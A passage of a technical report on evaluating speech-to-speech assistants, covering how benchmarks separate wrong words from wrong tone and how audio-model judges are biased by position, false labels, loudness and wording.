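A soft voice adds 2.2 points when the words are appropriate but only 0.4 when they are not, because an offer to book a check-up for a dog that has died gives little comfort even when spoken gently. A developer who improved only the voice of the worst reply would see a gain of 0.4 points and might conclude that voice hardly matters. Improving both the words and the voice would add 3.2 points.

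Part of this interaction comes from the scale. If the effects were additive, the reply with both faults would score 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Milder faults would keep scores further above that minimum.

The same four recordings can show whether a judge scores the words and the voice independently. If its score for the words drops when only the voice has changed, the voice has influenced that score.

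Benchmarks rarely have all four versions, because a system normally gives one reply to each item. Researchers therefore use other methods to separate words from voice, each with its own assumptions.

### Screening out wrong words

One method is to check the words first. *MINT-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-to-speech systems, where the correct words are known in advance. Each item has a text and an instruction about the voice, such as to sound like a young child. The benchmark has about 1,000 items each in English and Chinese, and about 300 in each of eight other languages.

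A speech recogniser transcribes each recording, and the recording passes if its word error rate is below a threshold for that language. The threshold is the average rate of the tested systems, excluding the highest and lowest. The published English rates give a threshold of about 2.2%, so one wrong word fails any text of up to 45 words, and most recordings need a perfect transcript to pass.

MINT-Bench doesn't discard the failed recordings. It multiplies the system's whole score by the share that passed:

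$$\text{IF} = p \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Here p is the share that passed, N is the number of recordings, and s is a score from 1 to 3 that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives for following the voice instruction. Only recordings with a 3 can earn two more points, for naturalness and expressiveness, in a second score, so a pleasant voice can't make up for an ignored instruction.

Multiplying by p mixes the two kinds of error again. A system that gets 90% of texts right and averages 2.0 for its voice scores 1.8, and so does one that gets 60% right and averages 3.0. The first needs a more controllable voice, while the second needs to misread fewer texts. Publishing p and the average of s separately would show the difference.

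The results show that correct words are weak evidence of correct delivery. On the English items, GPT-4o mini TTS and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar word error rates (1.7% and 1.4%), but they scored 1.69 and 2.44 for following voice instructions.

Screening works only if an error in the transcript reflects an error in the speech. Chen and colleagues don't apply the check to accents, stammering, damaged voices or sounds such as coughs, because recognisers often mishandle these even when the system has done what it should. The same problem could affect whispered or tearful replies. If recognisers make more mistakes with them, a strict screen will remove good examples of the delivery being studied, though a loose one lets wrong words through. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept recordings with a character error rate of up to 20% in *UltraVoice*, a collection of styled conversations for training.

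An assistant's reply has no fixed text to compare with, so an evaluator would have to screen it with a content judge. The voice scores would then cover different items for different systems. If a weak system answers only the easy, cheerful questions correctly, its voice is never scored on a reply to a grieving caller. Comparing two systems' voices only on items that both answered well avoids this problem, but leaves fewer items.

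### Keeping the words and changing the voice

If two recordings have the same words, a difference in their scores must come from the sound. Yang and colleagues had four synthesisers speak the same suitable replies. Three experts rated how well each reply fitted the user, giving average scores of 4.47 for gpt-4o-mini-tts, 4.26 for Sesame, 4.02 for CosyVoice and 3.97 for YourTTS.

The synthesisers also differ in clarity and in the speaker's voice, so the half-point range doesn't come only from tone. Using one synthesiser with several instructions is a better-controlled test, but an instruction to change one feature can change others too. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) used a single synthetic voice and varied pitch movement, tempo and loudness in all eight combinations. It then measured how much each instruction had also changed the features it was meant to leave unchanged.

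This method can also test the measuring tools. Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, synthesised Japanese sentences and swapped high and low pitch in some of the phrases. Fifteen native speakers rated the naturalness of these recordings, as did six automatic predictors, including UTMOS, which several benchmarks use to score speech:

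| Phrases with wrong pitch | Listeners | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.44 |
| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.47 |

None of the six predictors' scores changed by more than 0.1. This may be partly because the predictors had not been trained on Japanese speech, but researchers routinely use them across languages. UTMOS also tended to give lower-pitched speakers higher scores, with a correlation of −0.53 between pitch and score, while listeners showed almost no such preference (−0.06). A high UTMOS score is therefore poor evidence that a reply has the right intonation, let alone the right tone for the user.

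### Scoring the parts separately

*VoiceAssistant-Eval*, a benchmark with 10,497 items in 13 tasks, gives each reply three scores between 0 and 1, for content, speech and consistency. A text model, gpt-oss-20b, scores the content. The speech score is UTMOS divided by 5. The consistency score is based on comparing the model's text with a transcript of its audio. The final score is the product of these three scores, multiplied by 100. In role-play, it is also multiplied by a score for how well the model imitates a given voice.

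These are the results for five systems of 2025 on the speaking tasks, with the three parts shown as percentages:

| System | Content | Speech | Consistency | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.8 | 79.0 | 95.4 | 51.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.9 | 84.0 | 97.7 | 41.27 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 51.0 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 35.81 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 39.2 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 31.30 |
| Kimi-Audio | 48.1 | 54.5 | 83.6 | 21.66 |

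Kimi-Audio's final score is about half of Qwen2.5-Omni's, but its content score is nearly as high. Most of the gap comes from the sound of its speech. Step-Audio-2-mini has the opposite problem, with the most natural speech and the weakest content.

The separate content and speech scores don't distinguish content errors from tone errors as this report defines them. The speech score covers naturalness and fluency, so a clear, fluent voice can score well even if its tone is completely unsuitable for the user. Emotional appropriateness, for which the text model receives probabilities from an emotion classifier, is part of the content score, so a tone error can lower that score.

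The consistency score also misses mismatches between short texts. It counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other, but treats the two as identical if both have ten characters or fewer. The pharmacy's agent would therefore get a perfect consistency score if it wrote "fifteen" and said "fifty".

A manual review of 593 errors made by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B distinguished tone errors from content errors. In the speaking tasks, 9% of the errors were mismatched emotions and 7% were a lack of empathy, while 25% were insufficient answers and 23% were departures from what the user had asked.

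Multiplying scores also hides whether the faults occur in the same replies. *VocalBench-zh* reports how often the words suit an emotional user, how often the voice does, and how often both do. Subtracting the last figure from the other two gives something close to a two-by-two table for each system, in percent of replies:

| System | Both fit | Only the words fit | Only the voice fits | Neither fits |
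|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 58.0 | 38.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.0 | 58.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Freeze-Omni | 38.0 | 43.2 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| VocalNet-ML | 31.4 | 35.0 | 14.5 | 19.1 |

In nearly all of Qwen3-Omni's failures, only the voice is wrong. VocalNet-ML's voice fits in 47% of the replies with suitable words and 43% of the others, so choosing the right words seems to have little to do with using the right tone. Unlike the invented experiment, this table can't show how much each fault bothers the user, because it counts failures and has no overall rating.

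People can also score delivery separately. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) asks annotators how supportive a reply sounds, based on its tone, pacing, pitch and pauses. Their agreement (intraclass correlation) was 0.86 for delivery and 0.89 for coherence. But high agreement doesn't prove that they ignored the words, because they would also agree if kind words made the voice sound kinder to all of them. The top mark requires a warm, calm tone and patient pacing, which isn't what every user wants.

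### Describing the sound for a text judge

A text model can judge a voice if the sound is first turned into text. *Hearing Between the Lines* introduces TRACE, which uses this approach to choose between two spoken replies. The paper first collects new human judgements for two existing benchmarks, SpeakBench and the English part of *S2S-Arena*. One student per benchmark judged content, voice quality and paralinguistic cues separately before giving an overall verdict. The students could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad.

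The original labels gave only an overall result. On *S2S-Arena*, a judge that received just the transcripts agreed with those labels 78.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a judge that received the audio. On SpeakBench, the transcript judge agreed 59.8% of the time and the audio judge 51.4%. Agreement with these labels is therefore weak evidence that an audio judge responds to the voice. In the new labels for *S2S-Arena*, both replies handled the vocal cues badly in 55% of pairs, but the original rules forced people to pick a winner.

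TRACE compiles a description of each reply that includes a transcript, emotion and accent scores, predicted sound quality, pitch, loudness and speaking rate. A text model then gives one verdict each for content, voice quality and paralinguistic cues, and a fixed rule combines them. For SpeakBench, the rule puts content first and uses the voice to break ties. For S2S-Arena, a reply with unacceptable vocal cues can't be acceptable overall.

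These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the new human labels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model behind all three judges. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, shows what a judge would score by calling both replies bad every time:

| Judge | SpeakBench, vocal cues | SpeakBench, overall | *S2S-Arena*, vocal cues | *S2S-Arena*, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 29.8 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
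| Audio | 21.4 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 47.5 |
| TRACE | 39.6 | 68.6 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| Always "both bad" | 77.1 | 17.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 |

TRACE beat the other two judges in every column, but the last row makes its results for vocal cues look much weaker. Its overall result on *S2S-Arena* is no better than always answering "both bad". Much of its advantage there came from picking a winner less often than the audio judge when people thought both replies were bad (48.6% vs 70.7% of cases). But when people had a favourite, TRACE chose it less often than the audio judge (73.5% vs 86.7%). The overall result on SpeakBench is better evidence that the descriptions help.

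The method cost about a third as much as the audio judge on SpeakBench, and anyone who disagrees with a verdict can read the description behind it. But the text model has no way to correct a wrong description, and it may copy a label from the description instead of weighing the evidence.

Audio models often make errors when they describe speech freely. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared such descriptions with existing information about each recording, such as the speaker's accent, pitch and emotion. Language models graded the severity of invented or contradictory details. Qwen3-Omni's descriptions had severe errors in 18.2% of cases and MOSS-Audio's in 32.7%, although MOSS-Audio was the best at describing the aspect of the voice that the prompt asked for. Saying less reduces the risk of invention.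 MERaLiON-AudioLLM had severe errors in only 7.6% of cases, but its descriptions matched the known information poorly, at 3.62 out of 10, so they give a text judge little information about the voice.

### How ParaS2S judges a reply

The judge that Yang and colleagues built for ParaS2SBench also works in stages. Whisper transcribes the user and the reply. Separate classifiers identify the user's age, gender, emotion and sarcasm, and another model, AudioReasoner, describes the tone of the reply in free text. GPT-4.1 then uses these outputs to score how well the reply fits the user, from 1 to 5.

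In PolyTone training, the classifiers learned from recordings of the same words spoken in different styles, with 10,000 recordings for each of the four traits. As in the benchmark's own pairs, the words don't reveal the label, so a classifier has to use the voice.

To test the judge, the researchers took 200 prompts for each trait and collected replies from three speech-to-speech models and from synthesisers. Most of the synthesised replies had suitable words, but the researchers deliberately gave one set poor words or an unsuitable voice. Three experts scored the replies, and their majority score was the standard. The researchers dropped replies on which all three experts disagreed, which probably raised the correlations for every judge.

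| Judge | Source of the user's traits | Description of the reply's voice | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Audio | Audio | Audio | 0.618 |
| Staged | True labels | None | 0.757 |
| Staged | True labels | Tone description | 0.776 |
| Staged | True labels | Emotion label | 0.731 |
| Staged | True labels | Both | 0.743 |
| Staged | Classifiers trained on same-words recordings | Tone description | 0.723 |
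| Staged | Classifiers trained without them | Tone description | 0.701 |

All versions of the staged judge did better than GPT Audio, an end-to-end audio model. Yang and colleagues examined GPT Audio's reasoning and found that it often inferred the situation from the words and ignored vocal cues or described cues that were not in the audio. The fairest comparison for GPT Audio's score of 0.618 is with the last two rows, because those versions did not receive the true labels either.

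In the second row, the staged judge reached a correlation of 0.757 without any information about how the reply sounded. Adding the tone description raised this by only 0.019. Most of the judge's agreement with people therefore came from knowing the user's state and reading the words of the reply, understandably, because many of the replies differed greatly in wording. Its correlation on only the replies with identical, suitable words would better test how well it judges voices.

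Training on recordings that share the same words raised the correlation most where the voice matters most. It rose from 0.645 to 0.684 for emotion and from 0.669 to 0.703 for sarcasm, but only from 0.817 to 0.821 for age.

### Tone is not the same as emotion

Adding an emotion label for the reply made the judge worse, both on its own (0.731 compared with 0.757) and alongside the tone description (0.743 compared with 0.776). Yang and colleagues suggest this is because emotion and tone differ. An emotion is a state the speaker seems to be in, such as sadness or fear. A tone also expresses an attitude towards the listener, such as reassurance, apology or professional courtesy.

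Good replies often have a tone with no matching emotion label. If a classifier labels a reassuring voice "neutral", a text judge could penalize the reply as indifferent. One common list of six basic emotions includes anger, fear and disgust, which an assistant should rarely express. A model that describes the voice in its own words can call it "reassuring", if it identifies the tone correctly.

### The right ranking at the wrong level

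The judge ranked the eight sources of replies in the same order as the experts, except that two adjacent sources were swapped. But its scores for the three speech-to-speech models were often too high or too low. For emotion, it gave them averages of 3.49 to 3.71, about one point above the experts' 2.38 to 2.71. For gender, it gave them averages of 2.82 to 3.10, 0.56 to 0.70 below the experts'.

These errors largely cancel out when averaged over all four traits, leaving the judge's scores only 0.17 to 0.25 points too high. Comparing only the averages would therefore hide the errors, but they matter for individual traits. On emotion, the experts put the best synthesised replies 1.94 points ahead of the best speech-to-speech model, while the judge put them only 0.94 points ahead.

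The error also depends on whose scores count as correct. Ten untrained listeners, who heard a smaller sample, gave the same three models 3.51 to 3.95 for emotion. The judge's scores were therefore closer in level to theirs than to the experts', even though its instructions came from an expert guideline.

### Using the judge as a training reward

Yang and colleagues then used the judge to train Kimi-Audio. It was too slow to score replies during training, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to imitate it, using about 320,000 scored replies. For each recording from a user, Kimi-Audio produced eight replies, and the imitation scored them. The training signal for each reply was

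$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r is the reply's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. If four replies score 5 and four score 3, the better ones get +1 and the others −1. Training makes the first group more likely and the second less likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Kimi-Audio had to learn from example replies before it was trained on the reward, so that at least some of its own replies would be good. The examples produced most of the gain on the benchmark, raising the score from 2.35 to 3.96, and the reward then raised it to 4.38. The untrained listeners' ratings followed the same pattern. The reward's main benefit may be that it reduces how many examples are needed. With 20 hours of examples, the model trained on the reward did better than one trained on 100 hours of examples alone, but with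 five hours the reward gave no improvement.

Training also required a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Without it, performance on VoiceBench fell sharply, so the model was losing general ability as it got better at responding to tone.

With a single reward, a reply that scores 5 instead of 3 may have better words, a better tone or both, and training reinforces the whole reply. The full judge agreed with people almost as well without a description of the reply's voice, so Kimi-Audio may have learned more about what to say than about how to say it. The listeners also gave only one overall score, so their ratings don't show whether the words or the voice improved. Having them rate transcripts and recordings separately, before and after training, would help.

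*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) builds separate sets of preferred and rejected replies for meaning, audio quality, intelligibility and emotional consistency. It applies the meaning preferences directly to the text that the model generates, so a pleasant voice can't count as good content there.

### When the voice changes the message

In some replies, the voice determines what the words mean, but all these methods assume that the words have a meaning of their own and the voice adds to it.

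Sarcasm is the clearest case of a tone error that also makes the content wrong. Tu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says, "That's a fantastic idea," which praises the user's suggestion if spoken with excitement but rejects it if spoken sarcastically. If a user proposes a sensible plan and gets the sarcastic version, this counts as a tone error because the transcript is faultless, but the answer is wrong as well as rude. A text judge would give the content full marks because it would mistake the sarcasm for praise.

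A cheerful apology causes a different problem. "I'm sorry about your dog" expresses regret, but a bright voice makes it sound insincere, and the caller may feel that nobody has apologised at all. Suppose listeners also rate the earlier reply without its first sentence, leaving only the instructions for cancelling. The numbers are again invented:

| | Soft voice | Bright voice |
|---|---|---|
| With the apology | 4.6 | 2.4 |
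| Without the apology | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The apology raises the score by 0.8 points in the soft voice and lowers it by 0.8 in the bright voice, where it sounds like mockery. Its average effect is zero, which would wrongly suggest that apologising makes no difference. Whether the apology helps depends on the voice, so only the scores for each combination of wording and voice are informative here.

Emphasis can change what a listener understands from the same words. If a pharmacy's agent says, "You can take the *white* tablets tonight", the caller will probably skip the blue ones. If it says, "You can take the white tablets *tonight*", the caller may think that tomorrow is too late. The transcript is the same, so misplaced stress isn't a content error by the definition used here. It isn't a tone error either, since the emotion and attitude may be suitable. A general description such as "calm and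 clear" would also miss it. *When Text Misleads* (2026) instead gives a text model a record of acoustic cues at particular points in the speech, which could show which word was stressed if the measurements are good enough.

Takagi and colleagues point out that accent errors in Japanese can change a word's meaning, so a single error can affect both delivery and content. *Hashi*, for example, means "chopsticks" with one pitch pattern and "bridge" with another. A recogniser may hide such an error by writing the word that fits the sentence, as with the slurred number of drops.

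For replies like these, an evaluator can ask listeners what they understood before asking what they thought of the words or the voice. The pharmacy's caller could say which tablets they would take and when. A wrong answer would reveal a dangerous mistake that separate scores for content and tone could both miss, though it wouldn't show whether the wording or the stress caused it.

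## Whether audio-model judges use what they hear

Developers usually validate an audio-model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. For example, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SageLM* that their speech judge agrees with human evaluators 82.79% of the time. Such agreement is good evidence that a judge picks the replies people prefer, but much weaker evidence that it uses the sound of the voice. On the original *S2S-Arena* labels, a judge given only transcripts agreed with people as often as one given the audio.

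A judge that ignores the voice entirely could reach the same figure. Suppose the words alone decide which reply people prefer in a share w of the pairs, and the judge is right about a share a of those. If it guesses on the remaining pairs, its expected agreement is

$$A = wa + \frac{1-w}{2}$$

With w = 0.7 and a = 0.97, the result is 83%. Ge and colleagues' comparison gives evidence for this concern. The best judge that discarded acoustic information trailed SageLM by 7.42%, while the best of the other speech language models trailed it by 26.20%.

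To find out what a judge relies on, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the verdict changes. It should change if they alter the user's tone so that a different reply becomes the right one, but not if they only swap the order of two clips.

### What worked in AudioJudge

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJudge*, gave GPT-4o Audio pairs of recordings and asked questions with known answers, such as which clip has the faster speech. Each test had about 200 pairs, and two people who had not labelled the data took the same tests. These are the percentages correct, where guessing would give 50%:

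| Question | Basic prompt | Clips joined | Clips joined, four examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pronunciation? | 46.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which is faster? | 46.9 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Same speaker? | 61.5 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Better English speech? | 70.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Better Mandarin speech? | 70.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Better Thai speech? | 65.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

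With a basic prompt, the judge did no better than random guessing on pronunciation and speed. Joining the two clips into one recording raised its accuracy on pronunciation by 20 points. Adding four worked examples, also as joined audio, gave the judge its best average accuracy, 66.9%, compared with 60.2% for the basic prompt and 76.2% for people. No method tested brought its accuracy on speed close to the human level, and supplying the correct transcript lowered that accuracy to 39.1%.

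Audio-model judges ranked whole systems similarly to people. Manakul and colleagues created SpeakBench, a set of 82 spoken instructions, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. They collected 508 human judgements of replies from 13 systems. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.731 for GPT-4o Audio and 0.846 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they used separate prompts to judge the words, expressive delivery and speech quality, then took a majority vote, the correlations rose to 0.802 and 0.912.

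A judge can produce these rankings without hearing single items well, because averaging removes many individual mistakes and a weak system often fails in its words as well as its voice. The majority vote can also favor the wrong system. If one system tells the bedtime story in a clear, normal voice and another whispers a slightly worse story, the first can win by two votes to one, although whispering was the point of the task. The 2026 conference version of *AudioJudge* acknowledges that current models have limited reliability on fine vocal distinctions.

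Manakul and colleagues also checked for length bias, using pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good but in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every model they tested preferred the longer answer, although they had instructed it not to let length influence the verdict.

Each pair was presented in both orders to measure position bias. When judging the content of spoken answers, GPT-4o Audio gave the same verdict in both orders in 89.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.4%. But when asked which clip was faster, GPT-4o Audio chose the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of the pairs. Position bias also grew as the two clips became closer in quality.

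Noise had much less effect on judgements of content. When the noise was almost as loud as the speech, between 73% and 93% of GPT-4o Audio's verdicts stayed the same, depending on whether the original verdict was a tie, a win or a loss. So the judge could recover words well from a noisy recording, even though it was poor at comparing the pace of two clean ones.

### Same words, different tone

In August 2026, Miller and colleagues tested whether a judge's choice of reply depends on the user's tone. They used the 189 ambiguous sentences described earlier, each spoken in two emotions, with a reply written for each version. The judge gets one recording and both replies, and picks the reply that fits. A judge that ignores the voice makes the same choice for both recordings, so it gets one right and one wrong.

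In a control called matching, the judge gets both recordings and both replies and has to pair them up. Guessing gives 50% here too. The researchers ran both tasks on single remarks and on conversations of about ten turns:

| Judge | Remark, one recording | Remark, both recordings | Conversation, one recording | Conversation, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
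| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4% | 53.6% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| Median person | 63% | – | 90% | – |

The prompts used for these figures told the judge to focus only on the tone of a remark, or to find when the user's mood changed in a conversation. Without these instructions, Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly for only 55.2% of the single remarks.

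Gemini 3 Pro matched 91.0% of the recordings correctly, so it could evidently distinguish most of them. But in practice, a judge receives only one version of a conversation, without a second version in a different mood to compare it with.

Some of the gain from a second recording is expected, because two recordings provide more evidence than one. In the standard signal-detection model, an unbiased judge is right with probability Φ(d/2) given one recording and Φ(d/√2) given both, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and d measures how distinct the two tones are to the judge. An accuracy of 65.3% with one recording implies a d of about 0.79, which predicts 71% accuracy with both, well below the observed 91%.

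A general preference for one of the replies might explain the rest. A judge that always favours the more sympathetic reply will be wrong for one of the two recordings, but the matching task requires it to use each reply once. Such a preference is plausible. Miller and colleagues consider the replies balanced in quality, but in at least half the pairs, a text model rated one reply at least one point higher than the other for relevance on a five-point scale.

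### Hearing, knowing and combining

A judge that chooses the wrong reply may have misheard the emotion, or it may have heard anger but not known which reply suits an angry user. Miller and colleagues tested these two abilities separately. In the perception task, the judge chose which of two emotions was in the recording. In the response task, it received the transcript and the correct emotion in writing, then chose the reply.

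Each item therefore has three results: perception, response and the original judgement. If a judge passes only the response task, it probably failed to recognise the emotion in the audio. If it passes only the perception task, it recognised the emotion but can't work out how to respond to it. If it passes both and still makes the wrong judgement, it has failed to combine the two abilities. Miller and colleagues call this a Potemkin failure, after the fake villages, because the judge looks competent on each part but fails at the whole task.

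Gemini 3 Pro had Potemkin failures on 19% of the single remarks, or 26% of those on which it passed both of the easier tasks. GPT-4o more often failed at perception, so better hearing would help it more than it would help Gemini 3 Pro.

The separate results also predict how well a judge should do if it took one step after the other. Let P be its accuracy on perception and R its accuracy on responses. If errors in the two are unrelated, the expected accuracy is

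$$A = PR + (1-P)(1-R)$$

The second term is there because, with only two options, two mistakes cancel out. Miller and colleagues ran this two-step procedure by giving each judge its own emotion label as text:

| Judge | Perception | Response | Predicted | Two steps | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2% | 96.6% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 58.7% |
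| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 65.3% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3% | 80.7% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 57.7% | 56.1% | 53.8% |

The prediction is within about two points of the result for every judge in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 points lower when it had to judge directly than when it named the emotion first. *Hear2Act* found a similar effect in assistants, which acted much better after writing a note on the user's tone.

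The conversations are harder because the judge also has to work out why the user is upset. In one, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. Later the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms, and the assistant reports mixed reviews. This conversation has two versions with the same words, but the user sounds frazzled from the failed restaurant search onwards in one and only at the end in the other. The right reply apologises for the failure that caused the change in tone.

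Four students and one of the researchers scored between 87.5% and 93.9% on these items, while no judge scored significantly better than 58%. The people could also read a transcript, but three Gemini models given transcripts still scored between 54% and 56%. Scoring the replies one at a time didn't help either.

Gemini 3 Pro labelled the emotion correctly in 88.9% of the user's turns. Conversations have about five user turns, so if errors were independent, it would label every turn correctly in only 55% of conversations. Mishearing emotion isn't its only problem, because even when it received the correct emotion for every turn in writing, it chose the right reply in only 70.3% of cases.

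On an earlier version of the conversation test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the full dialogue and 75.4% with only the user's last turn, so it barely needed the rest of the conversation. Anyone building a similar test can check for this by removing the earlier turns and seeing whether accuracy drops.

### Copying a label

Evaluators often give a judge text along with the audio, such as a classifier's emotion label or a reference answer. TRACE relies on such descriptions. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that text is wrong.

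They used 240 recordings of actors reading two neutral sentences in eight emotions, and recordings in English, French, German and Japanese. Six judges had to name the emotion or the language. In the hardest condition, a judge received the recording together with a written description that included a transcript, acoustic details and a false label attributed to a classifier. These are the percentages correct:

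| Judge | Emotion, audio only | Emotion, audio and false label | Language, audio only | Language, audio and false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 38 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 35 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-Audio | 29 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Voxtral Small | 17 | 0 | 3 | 72 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 13 | 5 | 36 | 64 |

On emotion, five of the six judges fell to 10% or below, even though they had the recording. A conventional validation could easily have missed this, because a judge could look quite competent at recognising emotion by copying the classifier's label. Given the classifier's real label and no audio, five judges scored 80%, matching the classifier's own accuracy, and the sixth scored 69%. Given the acoustic details without any label, none scored above 19%.

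Four judges almost completely resisted the false label on language. Park and colleagues conclude that judges ignore a wrong label when they can check the answer in the audio. The results fit that conclusion, but judges could also identify the language from the written description, since a transcript in French shows that the speaker is using French. Much of the resistance came from this text, as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-Audio rejected every false language label even without the audio. Adding the recording did seem to help Audio Flamingo 3, which rose from 80% to 97%, and Qwen3-Omni Instruct, which rose from 86% to 100%.

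Park and colleagues also put a false reference label in different parts of the prompt, without the long description. GPT-Audio repeated the false emotion in 99% of cases when the label appeared as a hint in the rubric, and in 45% when it came after the question. Gemini 3 Flash's highest rate was 85%, when the label was in the system instruction.

A judge sometimes gives the false label by chance, and this is more likely when there are fewer options. The researchers corrected for this with

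$$F' = \max\left(0, \frac{F - \frac{1}{K-1}}{1 - \frac{1}{K-1}}\right)$$

where F is the share of false labels that the judge repeats and K is the number of options. Audio Flamingo 3 repeated 89% of the false language labels in the rubric. With four languages, chance is 33%, so the corrected rate is about 83%. It was the only judge that followed false language labels more often than chance, despite being the most resistant to false emotion labels in the long description.

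This matters for any rubric that tells a judge how the user or the reply should sound. If a prompt says that an appropriate reply would be gentle, a judge may rate a voice as gentle when it is not.

### Choosing a position

In pairwise judging, a model can take the shortcut of picking whichever clip is in a favoured position. Park and colleagues measure this by presenting each pair in both orders. The lock rate, ℓ, is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same position both times, and therefore a different clip each time. They report accuracy, g, separately.

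Because a locked judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, the two figures also reveal its accuracy, c, on the pairs where it stuck to one clip:

$$g = \frac{\ell}{2} + (1-\ell)c$$

The tests included 40 pairs in which one clip was clean and the other had noise as loud as the speech, and 60 pairs in which human ratings of naturalness differed by at least one point. The clips were in a single audio stream with a tone between them. All figures are percentages:

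| Judge | Clean or noisy: locked | Clean or noisy: correct | Naturalness: locked | Naturalness: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 98 | 42 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 38 | 26 | 55 | 58 |
| Voxtral Small | 60 | 60 | 87 | 48 |
| GPT-Audio | 97 | 51 | 76 | 52 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100 | 50 | 87 | 53 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Gemini 3 Flash chose the same position in both orders for 42% of the naturalness pairs, but by the formula it was right on about 83% of the rest. A low rate of such position-based choices isn't enough to make a judge reliable, as Qwen3-Omni Instruct shows. When it chose the same clip in both orders of the clean-or-noisy test, it chose the noisy one about nine times in ten.

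A judge can also succeed on one question and fail on another. Audio Flamingo 3 never compared the clean and noisy clips, but it picked the angry clip over a neutral one with 95% accuracy.

Since *AudioJudge* recommends joining the clips, Park and colleagues also tried sending them separately to the two judges that accept separate clips. This lowered GPT-Audio's lock rate on clean and noisy clips from 97% to 61%, but it also lowered its accuracy from 51% to 39%. When Gemini 3 Flash judged which of two clips had the same speaker as a third, its lock rate was 17% with the clips joined and 100% with them separate. Neither format is reliable for every judge, or for every question given to the same judge.

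### Louder clips and richer wording

A judge may use the audio but respond to the wrong features of it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (September 2026) tested whether loudness and wording affect judgements of speech quality. It covers six judges, five of which compare pairs, and includes ratings from 15 listeners on a sample of 60 pairs.

The researchers took 80 synthetic sentences and made copies that were 6 decibels louder but otherwise identical. The five judges preferred the louder copy 57.8% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. Listeners preferred it slightly more often, at 61.2%. The researchers call the preference a shortcut because the speech itself was no better, and a company could win by turning up the volume. A developer who wants to predict what people like could argue that the judges were right, but closer agreement with people here would make a judge a worse measure of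 quality.

The judges preferred richer wording more often than listeners did. The test used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and a longer version about the name Perth and its use around the world. The same synthetic voice read both sentences in each pair. The judges preferred the richer sentence 71% of the time, with individual judges ranging from 57% to 85%. Listeners preferred it 55% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance.

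Richer sentences also take longer to say, so the researchers tested length on its own. When they padded the short sentence with silence, its win rate against the original was 0.41. When they repeated the short sentence instead, the win rate was 0.46. The richer sentence had a win rate of 0.70 against the short one padded with silence to the same duration. The judges were therefore responding to the wording, not the clip's length. The length bias in *AudioJudge* may have a similar cause, since that test compared transcripts of different lengths without separating extra words from extra time.

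Telling the judge to ignore length and position barely helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for richer sentences went from 0.701 to 0.695.

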